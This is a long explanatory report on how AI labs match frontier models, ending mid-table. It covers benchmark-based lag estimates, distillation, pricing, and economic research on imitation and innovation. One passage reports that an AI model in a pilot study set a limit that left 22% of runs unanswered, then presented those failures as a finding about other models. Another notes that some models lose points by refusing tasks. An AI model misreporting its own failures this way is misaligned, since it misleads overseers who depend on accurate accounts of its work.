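# Fast followers in frontier AI: how rivals match leading models, how quickly and at what cost

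## What catching up with a frontier model means

A fast follower is a firm that matches a rival's new product soon after its release. Among the companies that build large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, this has usually taken months. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 74.4% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning but did not explain how to reproduce the method. In January 2025 the Chinese firm DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scored 79.8% on the same exam, and let anyone download it.

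Those two numbers aren't enough to show whether DeepSeek had caught up. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5% against o1's 77.3%. The 74.4% in mathematics came from a version of o1 that OpenAI had not yet released. The preview that customers could use scored 44.6% on the AIME and 73.3% on GPQA Diamond, so R1 beat it easily in mathematics and fell slightly short in science.

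A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. The leader is the firm that first reaches some capability, and a follower is a firm that reaches it later. The lag is the time between them on a stated measure, and the hardest part is choosing that measure.

### Building and releasing a model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers set these numbers in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The model underneath DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it to reproduce good answers to a collection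 of prompts, which takes less computing than training from scratch.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems and learns from how its attempts score, rather than from answers it is given to copy. For R1, DeepSeek drew sixteen attempts at each question and used a program to score them, checking mathematical results against the known answer or running code against test cases. Training pushed the model towards attempts that scored above the group's average and away from those that scored below it. The push was stronger the further a score was from the average, measured in the group's standard deviations. R1-Zero, an experimental version trained with RL but without fine-tuning on examples, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME during this training. Guo and colleagues attribute the gains to hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, applied to a pre-trained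 model that already had the potential. Most of these ingredients are not secret, though computing power is scarce.

Because the stages are separable, a firm can train an old base further instead of starting again from raw text each time the leader advances. The Beijing startup Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026, by further training July's Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the phone maker Xiaomi kept the previous model's base and spent far more on RL, according to *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026).

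The training run that produces the released model is only part of the cost. Developers first train many trial models to find out which data, designs and settings work. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that AI laboratories spend most of their computing budget on such experiments. A follower that already knows what worked could in principle skip many of them. Yet the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so what they learn from others does not remove the need for experiments of their own.

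A model's maker chooses how people can use it. A closed model stays on the maker's computers, and customers reach it through an app or an API, which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. The maker can change the price, refuse a customer or withhold part of the output. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning traces, the step-by-step text before the answer, and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further, and the maker cannot take it back. Developers may release the weights without the training data or the RL tasks. Brand and Lambert call it rare for a developer at Xiaomi's scale to release even some of its training environments.

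Some models go from API-only to open-weight within weeks. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October 2026 and put the weights online in early November, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Anyone measuring how far open-weight models lag has to choose which of those dates to use.

### The firms in December 2026

Three American companies lead the general rankings, all with closed models. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into an Intelligence Index. In mid-November, the index ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Meta sells models under the Muse name and has wavered for years between open and closed release. Elon Musk's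 laboratory has delayed its next model, Grok 5, according to ITBear科技资讯's *Grok 5延迟发布，马斯克押注6万亿参数与规模定律* (2026).

Chinese laboratories make the strongest open-weight models. Besides Moonshot and Xiaomi, they include DeepSeek, with V4.1 Flash, and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, with its GLM series. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in November and Alibaba released Qwen4-Max, according to *模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a monthly review by China's state news agency, 新华社. MiniMax launched M4 through its API on 4 December and promised to release the weights but gave no date, according to *MiniMax M4上线* (2026), a Chinese news digest from 凤凰网. These firms have much less computing power than their American rivals. Epoch AI's figures show that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

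France's Mistral makes the best model from outside the United States and China, but Downing (2026) places it behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. In the United States, Nvidia, Amazon and the startup Reflection also release open-weight models.

Followers can also be rich American companies. Google has spent much of 2026 chasing Anthropic and OpenAI with resources few companies can match. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, the analysts Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) admit that they were wrong to predict the demise of Google's Gemini models earlier in the year.

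### Four things a follower can match

Test scores are the most visible measure of catching up, but they are also easy to misread. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, two points above GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship, and three below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a new version, 60% of which rests on private tests or held-out answers that developers cannot train on. On the new version, Opus 5.5 again scored 58 and Astra rose to 57, while Kimi fell to 46.

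The claim that an open-weight model had come within three points of the frontier lasted less than a week. Artificial Analysis (2026) had a motive for changing the index, having already added private test sets in September "to prevent gaming", but this doesn't show that Moonshot gamed anything. The new version also added science and coding tasks and dropped three older tests, so Kimi may simply be weaker at the new tasks. It scored 34% on the new science tasks against Astra's 63%, but beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which stayed in the index.

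Even the leading models are about equal only on average. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but 164 to Fable's 167 in software engineering.

Usefulness in real work is a harder standard to meet. The testing platform Arena ranked models on more than 17,500 sessions in which users gave them long tasks of their own. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026). Kan and colleagues built GDPx from 206 hard professional tasks in fields such as chip design and law. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 16.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 10.9%. Carbon was proportionally closer to Fable on the Intelligence Index, where they scored 60 and 65. If anything, GDPx understates how far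 Carbon trails the other two models, because they lose points on tasks their safety filters refuse.

A model that matches the leader at work may still fall short of what an employer wants. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models on their institute's own tasks by the standards they apply to staff. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria. In one pilot study, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models under test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, and again none met the staff standard.

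Followers usually claim an advantage on price, but the size of that advantage depends on whether it is measured per token or per task. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses to finish it, which varies widely. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has the same token prices as Kimi, but on the new Intelligence Index it cost $1.27 per task against $10.04 for Opus 5.5, about an eighth as much, and scored three points lower. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* profile reports that Kimi used 150 million output tokens on the old index, against a median of 87 million, which offsets some of its discount.

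Leaders can cut prices too. After OpenAI's November releases, Artificial Analysis found that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models with the lowest cost per task for a given score. A month earlier, Brand and Lambert had found that DeepSeek dominated the equivalent chart of cost against score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark. Any claim that a model is cheaper for the same quality therefore needs to specify the date and the type of task.

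Market position is even less closely tied to test scores. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying ones, according to the Chinese trade publication 钛媒体's *Edge AI Daily 早报（12月4日）*. Chinese firms lead on other measures. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens in a single November week on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) puts their share of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main library of open-weight models, at 41%. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, and each figure covers only a small part of the market. Most Claude users do not go through OpenRouter, as Epoch AI points out, and a download by itself earns the developer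 nothing. Some customers are also out of reach regardless of a model's quality. In October, for example, the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek as a vendor in federal civilian procurement.

### How capability spreads

Followers catch up in several ways, and most firms use more than one. Only their own research can take them past the leader. DeepSeek's researchers invented the group-scoring method used for R1, and a shortage of computing power may push such firms to find methods that need less of it. Epoch AI doubts that this gives them an overall advantage, because testing ideas also takes computing power and most notable breakthroughs came from the richer laboratories.

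Any laboratory can use published methods if it makes the effort to read and rebuild them, and the largest laboratories read DeepSeek's papers too. People who change employer take unpublished knowledge with them, and they move between leaders and followers in both directions. The leaders have the advantage in pay, as early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

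Merely knowing that a result is possible also helps followers. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first had done it. A lab that has seen a rival succeed can put a lot of effort into research it might otherwise have thought too risky.

The last route is to distill a rival's model, which means training another model on text it has produced. American firms do this too. Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its Nemotron models, according to Brand and Lambert. Epoch AI thinks distillation helps a firm with little computing power more than any other route, though probably not enough to make up for a tenfold gap in computing power.

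Stealing a rival's weights is a crime and a security problem, and it leaves the thief no better able to build the next model.

In practice the routes are hard to tell apart, as R1 shows. DeepSeek had its own training method, but it also knew from OpenAI's public demonstration that RL could produce a strong reasoner. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the web pages in their pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have passed on some of those models' knowledge. The team says it did not include these answers deliberately. Nobody outside the company can say how much each factor contributed.

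### What the evidence can bear

Benchmark indices cover the most models over the longest period and express the gap in months. But developers can train towards public questions, and the measured gap depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of three months in October 2025, four months in the first part of 2026, and six to seven months in cybersecurity. Held-out tests, which both governments and private firms run, make training to the test much harder. But outsiders cannot inspect the questions, and there may be few of them. The physics test in the new Intelligence Index has 40, so each is worth two and a half percentage points. Trials on real work come closest to what customers care about, but they use small samples and reflect one employer's idea of good work.

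Case histories can show how a particular follower caught up, but people write them about the followers that succeeded. Cost estimates are less reliable because the firms disclose so little; Epoch AI calls its estimate of o1's training compute a "speculative guesstimate". Open reproductions and distillation experiments can isolate a cause, but usually in models far smaller than those at the frontier. Accusations of copying come from companies with a stake in the outcome, which often hold the only logs. Market data show what customers bought but seldom why, and research on the economics of imitation draws largely on industries whose products were very different from language models.

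Nearly all measures of lag also count from public releases. A leader may have had its model for months before releasing it, or may never release its best one. In either case, the follower is further behind than these measures suggest.

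## Economic theory and industry surveys on imitation

A lead of a few months may or may not be long enough for a firm to recover its research costs, depending on how large they are and how much the firm earns before and after rivals arrive. Economists studied these questions for decades before chatbots existed, mostly in industries such as chemicals, drugs and electronics.

### Why inventors capture only part of the benefit

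*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) treats invention as the production of information, which is expensive to discover and cheap to pass on. An inventor who sells information on the open market may create a competitor with the first sale, because the buyer can reproduce it almost for free. Keeping the information inside the firm protects it only partly, because using it reveals some of it and employees who change jobs take some with them. Selling it is also difficult because buyers can't tell what the information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay.

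Patents help, but Arrow doubted that any patent law could cover everything people learn from an invention. Suppose tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. The law might make everyone who uses the metal for that property pay the discoverer. But an inventor who tries chemically related metals is also using the discovery, and no practical law would make the inventor pay for that. OpenAI likewise had no way to charge its rivals for what they learned from the public demonstration of o1.

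A firm therefore pays for all of its research but collects only part of the benefit. Arrow concluded that private firms would do too little research, especially basic research. This is hard to fix because existing knowledge is used most efficiently when it is free to everyone, which leaves the inventor with no reward. Fast copying benefits an invention's current users but reduces the incentive to fund the next one.

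Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to measure the gap between the private and social returns to innovation. His *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 17 industrial innovations, most of them routine. The median rate of return was 25% for the innovating firm and 56% for society as a whole, which includes customers who pay lower prices. Two further studies covered 20 innovations each. The median private and social returns were 36% and 70% in the first, and 24% and 99% in the second. These are small samples, and Mansfield warned against basing much policy on them.

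*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) used data on many American firms over time to measure two effects of a firm's research. It can help other firms that work on similar technology, and it can hurt competitors by taking their customers. To isolate cause and effect, the paper used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others. The helpful effect was much larger, and the gross return to society was at least twice the private return. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen) extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of social to private returns on additional research had risen from three to four.

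Stronger protection would not necessarily be better. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, point out that larger rewards may draw more firms into duplicating each other's work. They also think that the rapid progress in semiconductors in the 1950s and 1960s, when firms built on one another's advances, might have been impossible under strong intellectual property rights.

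Arrow also compared a newcomer's incentive to invent with an established monopolist's. Suppose an old product earns 60 a month and a new one would earn 100. The newcomer would gain 100 by inventing it, but the monopolist would gain only 40 because it would give up the old income. Arrow's comparison assumes that the monopolist has no entrants to fear. An AI leader that expects a rival to take its old income within months has almost as much to gain from a new model as the rival does.

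### Complementary assets

An inventor whose idea is easy to copy can still make money if it owns the other things needed to make and sell the product, such as factories, distribution and a sales force. Economists call these complementary assets. Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, argued that where imitation is easy, the owners of these assets may collect the profit instead of the inventor.

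The ease of imitation depends on what economists call the appropriability regime. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* defines this as the conditions, other than firm and market structure, that govern how much profit an innovator can capture. The most important conditions are the nature of the technology and how well legal protection works.

The obvious complementary assets in frontier AI are computing power and customers, and Google has plenty of both. By Teece's argument, a richer laboratory may earn more from a better training method than the small laboratory that found it, and companies that sell chips or rent out data centres can profit whichever laboratory is ahead.

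### What imitation cost, and how long it took

Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements of imitation in 1981. They studied 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. Thirty-four already had imitators, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. The researchers counted everything an imitator had to spend to get a legal copy on sale, including research, a prototype or pilot plant, equipment, and the start of manufacturing and marketing. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long.

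The cost ratio varied widely between products. For about half of them, it was either below 40% or above 90%. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. Mansfield explains that this often happened because the innovator had specialised know-how that no patent disclosed and that rivals could not easily get.

The 70% also differs from the lag between launches, because Mansfield measured imitation time from the start of the imitator's own research, which could come before or after the innovator's launch. If a product takes its inventor 20 months and an imitator 14, an imitator that starts on launch day arrives 14 months behind, while one that learned of the project and started ten months before the launch arrives only four months behind.

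It matters how early rivals learn about an innovation. In 1985 Mansfield published data on this from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and generally learned the details of how a new one worked within about a year. Putting the knowledge to use takes longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to trace the spread of ideas between firms, and reports typical lags of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

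Patents slowed imitators less than one might expect. Rivals had imitated 60% of the successful patented products in the 1981 sample within four years of launch. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that patents raised the cost of imitation by less than 20% for 23 of 33 products and at least doubled it for six. Patents mattered most in drugs, where an imitator could otherwise work out a medicine's composition quickly and cheaply.

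Firms kept innovating even though they knew all this. Some relied on a barrier such as a well-known brand to put imitators off. More often, they expected the product to be profitable even after imitators arrived.

### How firms protect their lead

Levin and three colleagues ran what economists call the Yale survey, which asked 650 research executives in 130 lines of business how well various methods protected the advantage from a new process or product. The executives answered on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Levin and colleagues report these average ratings:

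| Means of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Cutting costs quickly through experience | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |

Respondents rated being early above patents for both processes and products. They said the main weakness of patents was that competitors could legally invent around them. Patents on products scored 6.5 in drugs but only 3.4 in computers. Levin and colleagues suggest this is because it is easy to show that two molecules are identical, but much harder to show that parts of two complicated systems do the same job in the same way.

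Survey respondents also estimated the cost and time needed to duplicate a competitor's innovation. For a major new product without a patent, the typical cost estimate was between 51% and 100% of the innovator's research cost in 98 of 127 industries, which fits the 1981 study. The typical time estimate was one to three years in 89 of 129 industries, and less than six months in only three. By comparison, DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released the o1 preview.

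These ratings are informed opinions, and executives in the same industry often disagreed. The survey also covered only firms with publicly traded securities, so it underrepresents start-ups, for which patents may be more valuable.

Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh ran a similar survey from Carnegie Mellon University in 1994 and received answers from 1,478 research laboratories. Instead of using a seven-point scale, they asked the more concrete question of what percentage of a firm's recent innovations each method had helped protect. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000) found that secrecy and lead time had each been effective for just over half of product innovations, while patents ranked last. Secrecy was clearly the most effective method for process innovations.

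Secrecy ranked much higher as a way to protect products in 1994 than in the earlier Yale survey. Among large firms in 33 comparable industries, it ranked first or second in none of the industries in the Yale survey, but in 24 of them in 1994. Cohen and colleagues could not explain the change, and the questions were worded differently in the two surveys. The researchers thought the change deserved more study because secrecy lets less knowledge spill over to other firms than any other method does.

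They also found that firms tended to rely on lead time together with manufacturing, sales and service, and they took this as support for Teece. An early start is worth more to a firm that can produce and sell in volume before rivals enter the market. Their measure counts innovations without weighting them by value, so a method that protects a tenth of a firm's innovations could be protecting most of their value.

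### Followers need research of their own

The Yale respondents' answers suggest that a follower still needs its own laboratory, and that copying costs more than Arrow's argument implies. When Levin and colleagues asked how firms learn about a rival's new product, independent research scored highest, at 5.00. Reverse engineering, which means taking the product apart to see how it works, scored 4.83. Licensing the technology scored 4.62, hiring the innovator's researchers 4.08, and reading publications or attending technical meetings 4.07.

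Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called a firm's ability to use technology developed by others its absorptive capacity. A firm builds this capacity largely by doing its own research, which teaches its staff to recognise which outside results matter, fill in what a publication leaves out, and adapt the results to their own products. One executive told the Yale researchers that working out what a competitor had done could also help a firm's research in other areas. Mansfield similarly reports that firms that spend more on research tend to adopt other firms' innovations sooner, and that countries that spend more on research in an industry tend to start making its new products sooner.

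This complicates Arrow's conclusion. Leaky knowledge lowers the reward for being first, but it also gives followers a reason to pay for research, because they can't use what leaks without doing research of their own. This may be partly why MiniMax and Zhipu spend so heavily on experiments.

### An illustration: when a short lead pays

The figures in this example are invented. A firm spends 1,000 on research and then earns 100 a month after running costs. As the only seller, it would break even after ten months. If a follower arrives after four months and the leader's earnings drop to 20 a month, the leader has recovered only 400 by then and needs another 30 months to recover the remaining 600.

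Few AI models sell for close to 34 months. If the lead lasts *L* months and the product sells for *T* months in total, the leader earns 100*L* + 20(*T* − *L*), or 80*L* + 20*T*. With a four-month lead and 12 months of sales, the leader earns 560, a loss of 440. To break even, it would need a lead of nine and a half months if the product sold for 12 months, or six and a half months if it sold for 24.

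As Teece's argument implies, the leader's earnings after the follower arrives can matter as much as the length of its lead. If loyal customers or better distribution let the leader keep earning 60 a month instead of 20, it would break even 10 months after the follower's arrival instead of 30.

The follower is not sure to do well either. If copying costs 650, Mansfield's average share, and the follower also earns 20 a month, it needs more than 32 months to get its money back. It has little reason to copy unless it can do so far more cheaply, has something else to sell alongside the model, or hopes to take the lead next time.

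### Where frontier AI fits and where it differs

AI laboratories use secrecy and lead time, two methods of protection that the surveyed executives rated highly. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, for example, and all the leading laboratories try to release their next model before rivals match the last one. The surveys did not collect the data on market shares and revenue needed to judge whether a lead is profitable.

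Language models are easier to copy through the product than goods in most of the industries the surveys covered. An engineer who takes a machine apart learns how it works but must still work out how to build one. A language model's answers can be used directly for distillation, so every sale gives the customer something a rival could use. But the maker of a closed model has more control over its customers than a company that sells machines, and Epoch AI adds that the leaders could keep their most powerful models to themselves or to selected customers. The answers also reveal little about how the developer trained the model. Training resembles an industrial process, and executives in the Yale survey thought secrecy worked better for processes than for products.

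Open-weight models are at the other extreme because rivals don't have to reconstruct anything. Any company with enough hardware can sell access to the same model, so the developer has to earn its return another way.

AI firms also replace their own models within months. Moonshot, for example, had a successor to Kimi K3 on sale after three months. A four-month lead is much shorter than the one to three years that most industries reported, but it may cover a large part of a model's useful life, though the leader would then have little time to earn anything after rivals catch up. The illustration is too pessimistic in one respect, because it charges all the research to a single product. A leader can reuse its methods, its experimental results and sometimes the old model itself for the next one, so a model that never pays for itself can still be a sensible investment.

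Arrow's problem is most severe when a copier needs only information, but a laboratory trying to match a frontier model also needs a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI points out that even a laboratory that understood a new model's methods on the day of release would still have to complete a training run, which might take three months while the leader moved on. Some published ideas are also worth more to laboratories with more computing power. For example, the efficiency gains from the transformer, the design behind modern language models, increase with the size of the training run.

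This is partly a difference of degree, since the imitators Mansfield studied also had to pay for plant and equipment. Mansfield found that industries where imitation was cheap tended to be less concentrated. Frontier AI has many followers but only three companies at the top of the general rankings, and the price of computing power is a plausible reason. The spillover studies don't show how far borrowed knowledge makes up for a shortage of computing power. They compare society's gains from research with the innovator's, and don't measure how much of the leader's spending a follower can avoid.

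## Lags measured on public benchmark indices

Most published estimates of how long rivals take to match a leading model come from public benchmark scores. In 2026, most of these estimates put the best open-weight models three to six months behind the best closed ones. But the estimated lag for any single model can change by months depending on which index is used or what counts as a match.

### Putting models on one scale

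No single benchmark can measure the lag over several years, because early benchmarks become too easy for newer models and older models score close to zero on newer benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. If the same models score lower on one benchmark than on another, Epoch AI can infer that the first is harder and adjust for this when it compares models tested on different benchmarks.

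Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. So if one model scores 39% on WeirdML and another scores 72% on ARC-AGI, the second model's ECI is about ten points higher.

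Epoch AI leaves out any model without at least four scores between 10% and 90%. It estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a five-point difference corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that a model could complete about half the time, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

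Because the estimates depend on one another, new results can change old scores. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. By September the gap between the same two models had grown to 10.7 points.

### From points to months

One way to convert a score gap into months is to divide it by the rate at which the best score is rising. Epoch AI finds that this rate has been 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points equals a lag of about seven months.

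The more common method is to find when the leader first reached the follower's current score. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with an ECI of 157.3. The first closed model to score that high was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March with a score of 158.6. By this count, Kimi K3 was 133 days, or 4.4 months, behind. But each score's 90% interval is about five points wide, so the two models may be equally capable. If they are treated as equal, the lag is 84 days, counted from OpenAI's release of the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April.

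Both figures are backward-looking, meaning they give the age of the leader's model that the follower now equals. A forward-looking lag is the time until followers equal today's leader. *How far behind are open models?*, a blog post by the team that runs WeirdML, points out that only the backward-looking lag can be known today. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest ECI in the data of 1 September 2026. No open-weight model had matched it in the 84 days since its release, so its forward-looking lag was at least that long. Averaging only the leaders that have already been matched leaves out cases like this and makes recent lags look too short. The WeirdML team avoids the problem by dating each lag to the follower's release.

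The average lag also depends on which days it covers. Between releases, a follower's lag grows by a day every day, so an average over every day is longer than an average over the followers' release dates.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been an average of 3.5 months behind the leading models since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), which it rounded to three. The average gap in scores was 7 points (interval 0 to 14). Epoch AI counted a follower as having caught up when the difference was not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months even though it scored a point lower. At times there was no gap. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

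In its next estimate, from May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11, for January to May of that year. It used a lenient test, resampling the benchmark scores and treating an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months, close to the seven months the frontier usually takes to gain 8 points. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap has widened, because the earlier figure was so uncertain and Epoch AI averaged over score levels in the first study and over days in the second.

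Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch attributes the close resemblance between this gap and the one between open and closed models to the fact that nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The average is still twice the 3.5-month lag for open-weight models, probably in part because the Chinese comparison used a stricter rule, counting models as equal only if they were within one point of each other. Meta's models also shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one. When the WeirdML team repeated its analysis with Chinese open models only, the results barely changed from July 2024 onwards, but the earlier gaps were notably larger.

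Followers appear closer to the leaders on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) takes the 23 open-weight models that outscored all earlier open-weight models, and measures how long each came after the first closed model to score at least as high. In June 2026 the best of them, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind. The largest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, so open-weight models seem to have been catching up fast.

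Applying the same rule to Epoch AI's September scores reverses the trend, giving a lag of 3.4 months for DeepSeek-V3 and 6.9 months for GLM-5.2. Two models can't establish a trend, but they show how much the measured lag depends on the index. The Artificial Analysis figures come from a 2026 version of its index, which uses hard, recent tests, so the older models' scores cluster near the bottom of the scale. *How far behind is open-source AI?* acknowledges that the order of the weakest models is noisy.

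In June, Dborin (2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. The line reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not take the forecast very seriously, and repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks. The average lag across those benchmarks was flat, at just under five months.

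*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Other figures from the autumn are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a gap of five ECI points on 1 September, or a little over four months at 14 points a year. It also estimates a lag of 4.4 months using data on the length of tasks models can complete from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but its ECI figure agrees with Epoch AI's own data. The lag can be longer on narrower skills, as it is in cybersecurity. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

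The WeirdML team estimates a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and found longer lags on private ones. It also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

### SemiAnalysis's three eras

The research firm SemiAnalysis came to the opposite conclusion about the trend. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against using one set of benchmarks for all years, because developers improve on each test until it no longer separates their models. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different tests in each to measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began the era.

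They ran most of the tests themselves, using software and hardware from the time of each open model's release. On each test, they set the era's best result to 100 and scored the other models relative to it. They then averaged the scores, weighting each test equally.

The first era's tests included school mathematics problems and short programming exercises. On these, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2-70B scored 39.9. Open-weight models closed that gap in July 2024, when Llama 3.1-405B scored 86, nearly 17 months after OpenAI first offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview, open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up. On long agent tasks such as software engineering and web research, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time needed to close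 the gap halves with each era.

Three eras give only two changes to judge a trend by, and the second depends on which model one picks as the leader of the agent era. The lag fell from 8.5 months to either 4.8 months, a drop of 44%, or six months, a drop of 29%. Cloutier and colleagues say that most experts date the agent era from Opus 4.5, although GPT-5.2 did better on their tests.

The choice matters even more in the first era. When Llama 2-70B came out in July 2023, OpenAI's best model was GPT-4, which had been available since March. Llama 2-70B scores slightly higher on ECI than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so an open-weight model had matched that version within five weeks. Matching GPT-4 on the same index took 16 months. A study that used ECI and started from the June version of GPT-3.5 Turbo would find that the closing time rose between the first era and the second.

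Kimi K3 scores above Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's agent tests, but Cloutier and other SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better product and partly to the limits of benchmarks, especially public ones.

### Worked example: o1-preview and R1

OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 show how the definitions produce different lags. DeepSeek followed the first R1 with an improved version in May 2025. These are the dates and Epoch AI's scores as of September 2026:

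| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 |
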